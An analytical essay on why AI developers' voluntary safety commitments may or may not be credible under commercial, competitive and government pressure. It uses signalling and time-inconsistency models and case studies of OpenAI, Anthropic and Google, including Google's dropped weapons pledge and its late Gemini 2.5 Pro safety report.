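# Commercial Pressure and the Credibility of AI Developers' Safety Commitments

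## What makes a developer's safety commitment believable?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will keep those models from doing serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. OpenAI tests its new models for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If a model has one of these abilities, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also promises to halt development of any model that reaches a higher grade of danger, labeled Critical, until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be. A model would reach that grade if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help.

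A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will take, or refrain from, a specified action to reduce risk from its AI systems. Publishing one costs OpenAI almost nothing, but the company loses sales later when it holds back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. OpenAI has also kept some discretion. Its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a Critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

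Credibility here means the probability an observer assigns to the developer keeping its commitment when doing so is expensive. The developer's sincerity matters to that probability, but outsiders can't observe it, whereas they can see, at least roughly, what the developer would lose by breaking the commitment.

### Commitments, conditions, goals and recommendations

Much of what developers publish about safety promises nothing, so it helps to separate commitments from other statements. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the conduct of AI companies, urges them to explain their plans for various situations and to distinguish those plans from binding commitments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains both kinds of statement and several others. Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its current filters and security controls against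 chemical and biological weapons misuse, whatever its competitors do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". And it recommends measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A developer that drops an outright commitment has broken its word, while missing a goal is only embarrassing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers another example of a goal. The company treats safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, as an "aspirational north star", so it could fall short without breaking a commitment. A recommendation binds the developer making it even less, since it mainly describes what everyone ought to do.

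OpenAI's promise about dangerous models is another type of commitment, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to add them. In his example, X is the ability to coach a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that coaching, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model.

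The appeal of a conditional safety commitment is as much political as technical. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign it, and so can a sceptic who expects them never to arrive, because the sceptic thinks the condition will not be met. But a sceptic who signs without expecting to have to act on the promise gives the public little evidence of how they will behave if they turn out to be wrong.

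Someone also has to decide whether the "if" condition has been met. Developers cannot run the ideal test, which would have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, so they rely on safer and easier proxies. A model that looks harmless in those tests may prove more capable with different prompts or more tools. The developer usually runs the tests and has a stake in the result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it had come to need assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds.

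Developers sometimes disclose results that are inconvenient for them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model at that level. This counts in OpenAI's favour, although the company was still assessing its own model.

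Some commitments have conditions about rivals instead of models. For measures that would be costly and ineffective if one company acted alone, AI Lab Watch suggests that each company commit to acting if it gets assurance that all the others will too. Anthropic has adopted a few conditions about rivals. For instance, it says that if it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Outsiders will know even less about whether such a scenario applies than Anthropic, which concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

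A document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards is usually called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. Governments encouraged this, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write frameworks in time for the next summit, in France. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements. Its older framework still covers practices that go beyond the law, and those depend on the company keeping its word.

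### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it or abandoning it. A cautious developer would build safeguards even if nobody was watching. An opportunistic one wants the customers, recruits and friendly regulators that come with a reputation for caution, but will skip the safeguards once they get in the way. If promising requires no sacrifice, both will promise, in much the same words, and the reader cannot tell them apart by their promises. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that AI companies' statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They carry information only if the companies that make them really do behave better.

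*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the classic account of how a signal can carry information, describes an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is but can see the applicant's education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* in money and effort, and the more productive ones *y*/2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity in this example.

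Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level of education *y*\* and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant who studies up to *y*\* ends up with 2 − *y*\*, and won't study if that is less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, and will study if that is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Only the more productive applicants then study, so the employer's belief about education is correct, even though nobody learned anything useful at school.

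Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal must be easier for the better applicants to acquire, not simply that it must be expensive, as people often conclude. If schooling were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and a degree would distinguish nobody. Any standard *y*\* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants equally well, so a standard of 1.9 wastes more of the productive applicants' effort than a standard of 1.1 and gives the employer no extra information.

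The same reasoning applies to developers. Let *B* be the benefit of being believed, and let a credible-looking promise cost the cautious developer *c*₁ and the opportunist *c*₂. The promise separates the two when

*c*₁ ≤ *B* < *c*₂.

(In Spence's example *B* is 1, the extra wage, and the costs are *y*\*/2 and *y*\*.)

Suppose *B* = 10 and the costs are 6 for the cautious developer and 14 for the opportunist. The cautious developer makes the promise because it gains 4, while the opportunist would lose 4 and stays quiet. Anyone who hears the promise can therefore infer that a cautious developer made it. This gap in costs is plausible. A cautious developer would have hired the safety staff anyway, and a delayed release hurts it less because it counts an avoided disaster as a gain.

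If the opportunist's cost falls to 8, perhaps because the wording is loose enough for a cheap imitation of the safeguards to pass, promising now earns it 2, and both developers promise. An observer who thought beforehand that half of all developers were cautious still thinks so after hearing the promise. The cautious developer's cost is still 6, but it no longer gets any credit for it. Rosenstock calls the underlying problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

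The condition can fail in other ways. If *B* rises to 15, a cost of 14 no longer deters the opportunist, so the more the market rewards a reputation for safety, the more a promise must cost the opportunist. If instead the cautious developer's cost rises above 10, nobody promises. Rosenstock warns of this danger when she writes that expensive signals "might be incompatible with competitive success".

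### Four ways to attach a cost

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this thinking to AI, using four mechanisms from the academic literature on signalling. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts the same four by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

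| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

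CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs rather badly, because a testing laboratory costs the same whether or not its owner later ignores the results. If the laboratory signals anything, it does so as education does in Spence's model, because an opportunist would not think it worth buying.

Patell and Guest doubt that a sunk cost would deter an opportunist in the case they study, the United States trying to reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it plans to exploit the trust, so it will willingly match any sunk cost. In the terms used above, *B* may differ between the two senders. If the opportunist expects to gain 16 from being believed, a cost of 14 won't stop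 it. Companies have less at stake than states, but the same worry applies wherever a reputation for safety is worth most to the developer that means to abuse it.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models comes close to an installment cost, which is an ongoing cost that the sender of a signal cannot choose to reduce later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a serious running expense, but the figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company could cut back the monitoring at any time.

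Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. A developer that pays for interpretable models spends the money up front and may recover some of it through easier checking and fewer failures, provided it uses what it built. Patell and Guest discuss a purer version for states, in which a state puts assets in escrow, gets them back if it honours the commitment, and forfeits them if it doesn't. A company could post a bond on the same terms.

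### Why the penalty matters most

In most safety commitments, a developer binds itself by saying publicly what it will do and inviting everyone to hold it to that. Such a promise is easy to make, so its credibility depends almost entirely on the penalty for breaking it.

Keeping the promise would cost the opportunist 14, but it could also make the promise and break it. Its real cost of promising is therefore the cost of keeping its word or the penalty for breaking it, whichever is smaller. With a penalty of 8, promising costs the opportunist 8, however demanding the safeguards look on paper. It promises, gains 10 from being believed, breaks the promise when it falls due and comes out 2 ahead. The cautious developer keeps the promise because doing so costs it only 6. Until the due date, the two look identical. To deter the opportunist from promising, the penalty has to exceed 10, the whole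 benefit of being believed. This is the expected penalty, so a loss of 20 that follows only two in five breaches counts as 8.

A large enough penalty can also make a promise reliable without revealing anything about the developer's character. If *B* rises to 16 and the penalty to 20, the opportunist promises, because keeping its word costs 14, and then keeps its word, because breaking it would cost 20. Patell and Guest similarly distinguish conveying information about intentions from changing what the sender has reason to do. The incentive can be enough for a regulator who only wants the safeguards built. An employee deciding whether to join the company may also want information about its intentions, since many decisions will fall outside its promises.

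The penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment comes mostly from other people's reactions, such as customers leaving, staff resigning or officials drafting rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, language the company removed in February 2026. Williams and Freund think the implied promise to pause had raised the reputational stakes, because deploying without those safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. But they say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They expected the penalty to be too small, partly because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

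The developer has considerable influence over the size of that penalty because it writes the promise. If it promises to minimise risk "sufficiently", critics and the company can disagree indefinitely about whether it has broken the promise. It can also amend the promise before doing something that would have broken it. Anthropic's current rules require the chief executive and a designated safety officer to propose any change, and the board to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders will see the change but may get no advance notice.

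## How does commercial pressure weaken a safety commitment?

A developer gets most of the benefit of a safety commitment well before it has to give up much to keep it. Recruits join, customers sign contracts and officials hold off on new rules because they believe the promise. A year or two later, the developer finishes a model that it promised not to release without better safeguards. By then it has already gained from being believed, so it compares only what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by releasing the model.

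A promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. This can be true even if the announcement was sincere and the government's values haven't changed, because its options are different once the houses exist. Builders can predict this, so they ignore the announcement.

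In the same way, observers who expect a developer to want to abandon its promise later will give the promise little weight now. This also hurts sincere developers, because they can't easily prove that they would keep their promises. Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing discretion with rules that policymakers cannot easily change, but AI developers mostly write their own rules and can rewrite them.

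### When a sincere promise fails

Let *K* be what it costs the developer to keep its commitment when it falls due, and let *L* be what it would lose by breaking it, including any of the original benefit that it would forfeit. The developer keeps the commitment only if

*K* ≤ *L*.

Suppose the commitment requires the developer to hold back a new model for one quarter. Its revenue is *R* a quarter, and waiting costs it a share *s* of that revenue, mostly because customers go to rivals. The developer also cares about preventing harm, and it values the harm it avoids by waiting at *V*. Then

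*K* = *sR* − *V*.

The table below starts with the cautious developer from the previous section, which faced a cost of 6 for keeping its promise and a penalty of 8 for breaking it.

| Situation when the promise falls due | *R* | *s* | *V* | *K* | *L* | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer expected | 50 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Revenue has doubled | 100 | 20% | 4 | 16 | 8 | No |
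| Rivals have caught up | 50 | 40% | 4 | 16 | 8 | No |
| Both | 100 | 40% | 4 | 36 | 8 | No |

The developer meant what it said in every row. Either change alone adds 10 to *K*, but the two together add 30, because the developer now stands to lose a larger share of a larger sum. To keep its promise in the last row, it would have to value the avoided harm at 32, eight times as much as when it made the promise. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model could have predicted that it would change course, whereas this developer may have expected *K* to stay at 6.

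The weakest assumption here is that *L* stays fixed. A larger company has more customers to lose, and if breaking the promise also drove away 40% of them, *L* would grow as fast as *K* at any size. Concern about harm could grow too, as models become more dangerous. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, which suggests that the company would lose something by breaking a promise. But a customer who came for a good coding tool may not care much about a change in a policy document. A promise can survive rapid growth if the penalty for breaking it grows about as fast as the business, but nothing guarantees that the penalty will grow that fast.

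### Rivals and customers

When a rival releases a comparable model, *s* goes up, because customers no longer have to wait. Anthropic's 2026 accounts give some idea of how fast its position can change. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion, then rose by 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator on November 2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had for a time compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. Growth also gets harder from a larger base, so the accounts can't show how much of the slowdown was due to rivals.

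Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers it already had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Businesses that increased their spending that fast may also be able to cut it fast. When Anthropic first filed to go public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make a delayed release less costly.

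Customers mostly weaken safety commitments indirectly, by asking for lower prices and the newest model when safeguards take computing power and time. Computing power is probably the smaller problem. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Monitoring all of that use at the 20% overhead that OpenAI reports for its own monitoring would have added about $0.5 billion, or 3% of revenue. If a delayed model had kept Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at the second-quarter level, the company would have taken in $5.4 billion less that quarter. These rough estimates suggest that commercial pressure is strongest on promises to hold a model back.

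### Investors and computing bills

Anthropic's investors have paid in advance for growth. The company sold shares in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some months earlier, when the valuation was $965 billion, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify it, assuming the company kept 40% to 50% of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Anthropic would need less revenue with higher margins, but it would still have to grow several times over. Morningstar tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards "could ever slow product releases" or limit what the company can earn from its most capable models.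 Investors who follow this advice will see a possible reason to sell when Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

In the November 2 filing, Anthropic also reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although Anthropic will pay it over roughly two decades. The figure excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total had reached $900.9 billion by the time the shares began trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). OpenAI has so far filed its prospectus only confidentially, so investors cannot yet make the same calculation from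 a public filing.

Anthropic owes much of this money however little its customers use its models. The company says in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It has a good reason to sign long contracts, because computing power costs much more at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter and named this as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. But long contracts leave it less able to wait. Suppliers can sue a company that doesn't pay them, while people who relied on a voluntary safety commitment can usually only complain. If Anthropic can't both pay its suppliers and keep its safety commitments, it has a strong incentive to pay the suppliers.

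A safety commitment may also take effect just when delay would most harm the developer's business. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would trigger additional safety requirements. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company concedes that it would lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic's business depends on the same capability that calls for more caution.

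Commercial pressure does not yet threaten Anthropic's survival. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue, according to Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Parekh also calculates that it spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, down from $2.51 at the start of 2025. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model by some months. It would lose market share and growth, which a company can always find reasons to protect, but it could not truthfully say that it had no choice.

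### Government contracts and government coercion

A government can put pressure on a developer by being a large customer. It may want to use a model in ways the developer forbids, and it may buy from another supplier if the developer won't change its terms. The developer then loses the contract and perhaps some prestige. Any large customer can exert this kind of commercial pressure, which raises *K* by roughly the value of the contract.

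Governments can also impose losses that no customer could. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors that customers may delay or forgo buying its products because of the dispute. These would be lost sales, like those lost to a rival's release, but the cause would be the state using its authority to punish a refusal.

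Competitors and governments exert pressure differently. A rival that releases a better model wants customers and usually doesn't care what the developer's safety policy says. A government that wants a particular concession can keep adding penalties until *K* exceeds *L*. A penalty large enough to deter the developer from giving in to a customer may therefore be far too small to deter it from giving in to a government. However, courts can strike down a government's penalty, while they can't order customers to come back. Judges have so far disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

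### Clauses about rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their requirements in response to rivals. When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

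These conditions restrain OpenAI, especially the promise to say publicly that it has lowered its requirements. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and two of them become easier to meet as rivals become more reckless. If a competitor's unprotected model is already helping people attack computer systems, a second such model may add little to the overall risk, and OpenAI would have to do very little to stay more protective than that competitor.

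In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do much less for society unless developers adopt them widely, and it presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

OpenAI's requirements apply until a rival's release gives it grounds to lower them. Google DeepMind left open whether it would adopt the protocols at all if others did not, and it could hold off without pointing to a particular release. That passage also did not commit it to announcing such a decision or staying ahead of its least careful rival. An outsider could therefore catch OpenAI breaking its clause, for example if it lowered its safeguards without telling anyone, but would struggle to catch Google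 DeepMind breaking its own. Anthropic also has conditions about competitors, but exempts some safeguards from them.

OpenAI may soon change the framework's wording. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. When OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached that threshold, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement.

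An escape clause reduces *L* because a developer that relaxes its safeguards under a published clause can say it has kept to its policy, so fewer people will treat the change as a breach. Suppose *L* falls from 8 to 3 once a rival has released an unprotected model. The developer in the first row of the table, for which *K* was only 6, would then relax its safeguards too, even though its revenue had not grown and it had lost no customers to the release. The clause also takes effect just when a rival's release is likely to be raising *K*.

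### Honest conditions or a chain reaction?

Defenders say developers who include these clauses are being honest about a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers held back dangerous models, but a developer that holds back alone bears the whole cost and may barely reduce the danger, since the public can get a similar model elsewhere. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators' help. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make a similar case for shared rules in an OpenAI post.

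If that is right, a developer would break even an unconditional promise to hold back once a rival went ahead, because *K* would exceed *L*. A developer that states the exception beforehand describes more accurately what it will do. Its other promises may also become more believable, since they don't come with one that nobody expects it to keep.

One company's exception can trigger another's. In a hypothetical case with three developers, safeguards are rated on a scale where 10 is full protection. Developer C releases a model with safeguards at 4. Developer A has a clause like OpenAI's, so it may drop to 5, just above C. Developer B has a looser clause with no minimum, and it drops to 2. B is now the least careful, so A may drop to 3. A and B might both have stayed at 10 if C had behaved well, yet both end up below C. If both had promised to remain more protective than C, neither could have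 gone below 4. Such a minimum helps, but it works well only if everyone adopts it.

The chain can also start by mistake. Developers don't know much about one another's safeguards, and a company under pressure to release has a reason to assume that its rivals' are weak. If A wrongly concludes that C's protections are weak and lowers its own, B will then be responding to a real reduction. The risk also grows with the number of companies. Suppose each of eleven rivals has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 69%. An exception that any single rival can trigger is therefore likely to come into use fairly soon, even if most of the industry is careful.

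A developer can admit that some safety measures depend on rivals acting too without exempting itself from every commitment. The case for an exemption is strongest for long delays, which are expensive and do little good if other developers go ahead. Even there, "impossible" is too strong, since OpenAI says it has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage. The case is much weaker for monitoring or misuse filters, which may cost a few percent of revenue and still stop some attackers whatever rivals do. An exemption clause limited to long delays would let a developer admit what it can't do alone while keeping its less expensive safeguards in place. OpenAI's clause refers to its requirements in general, not only to delays.

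Companies can also write conditions that strengthen safeguards. AI Lab Watch, for example, suggests that each company commit to costly measures once all the others do. Such a promise can't start a race to weaken safeguards, but a single company can stop it from taking effect by refusing to join. OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It has not yet specified the exact threshold for the first check or what a developer would have to do to pass that check.

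## How well have AI developers kept their commitments?

Developers' record on earlier safety commitments can help in estimating whether they will keep new ones. They have often kept promises to publish a policy or join a forum, but their record looks worse on promises that took computing power, time or contracts away from the business. This conclusion is rough because the evidence is patchy. The most systematic study covers only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and the best-known individual cases became public because somebody complained.

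### What sixteen companies disclosed

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

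In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

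The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Their next-lowest average was 34.4%, for third-party reporting of flaws. They did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92.2%, but that average is inflated because companies that make no such models mostly got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.

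These scores measure public disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and silence is easiest to excuse on security, because a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of bad security and much better evidence that outsiders can't check. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have complied in private. They also point out that, for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to show it met the indicator, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

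The method can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

The scores also cannot show that a promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had good reason to advertise anyway. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for catching insiders who might steal model weights. Such a programme costs money and attracts few customers. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary secrecy about security.

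In an earlier check, in 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Both checks relied on the companies' own accounts, and Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but a tracker built this way will rarely reveal that a company has quietly stopped keeping a promise.

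### Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

Google made its best-known promise about AI in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It called its principles "concrete standards" but also mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, so a military contract did not in itself break the pledge.

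The list disappeared on February 4, 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the page with earlier screenshots and found the whole passage gone. The same day, Google announced in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that it was updating its principles. It cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", a complex geopolitical landscape and the belief that democracies should lead in AI. In place of the list, Google promised to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The post doesn't mention weapons or that Google had removed anything. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

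Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In April 2026, Google extended its contract to classified networks, reportedly for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that this phrase comes from a single anonymous source and that Google has not confirmed it.

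The order of events suggests that the pledge had become inconvenient, but it doesn't prove that Google dropped it to win these contracts. $200 million is small for a company of Google's size. Google's stated reasons are also consistent with a sincere change of mind about whether democracies should arm themselves with AI. Many people who don't sell to the Pentagon believe they should.

There is better evidence that the penalty for dropping the pledge had shrunk. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that in 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the Maven contract lapse. In 2026, close to 600 signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand eventually signed, but Google went ahead with the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan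 that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. In the previous section's terms, *L* had fallen, so even a modest *K* could exceed it.

Google has still turned down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It gave up a chance at the money a year after deleting the rule that might have required it to withdraw. Alex Turner, who fought the classified deal as a Google DeepMind researcher, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That may well be true of how executives make decisions. But outsiders can't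 check Google's conduct against an internal review the way they could with the 2018 list.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations, and to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments help to assess the risks of their models. Google had made a similar reporting promise to the White House the year before.

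On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model so far, without publishing a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's head of product for Gemini said instead that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a report when the model was ready for full production. But Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME reported.

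Google published the first model card, a short document describing a model and its testing, 22 days after the model's release, and included little about safety. In a fuller version on April 28, it described "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in the model's abilities in areas including hacking, and said outside testers had taken part, but did not name them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honour its commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and told TIME that the testers included three outside organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute had received the model only after its release.

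Google can defend the delay on literal grounds, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting. Its defence on outside testing is weaker. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing from PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, makes the same distinction. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain who else is involved, since Google hadn't said whether governments took part even when reporters asked. PauseAI isn't neutral, but the text supports it on this point. Although the words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, it must still say whether anyone was involved.

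The evidence that commercial pressure contributed to the delays is circumstantial. While widening access to the model, Google said it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which miss such basic commitments are releasing models too quickly "in their competitive rush to dominate the field". He inferred this from the delays. If Google had finished its tests before the release, as it says, it could have published a report that day by taking only the time needed to write up the results. Google apparently expected that publishing late would hurt it less than taking that time.

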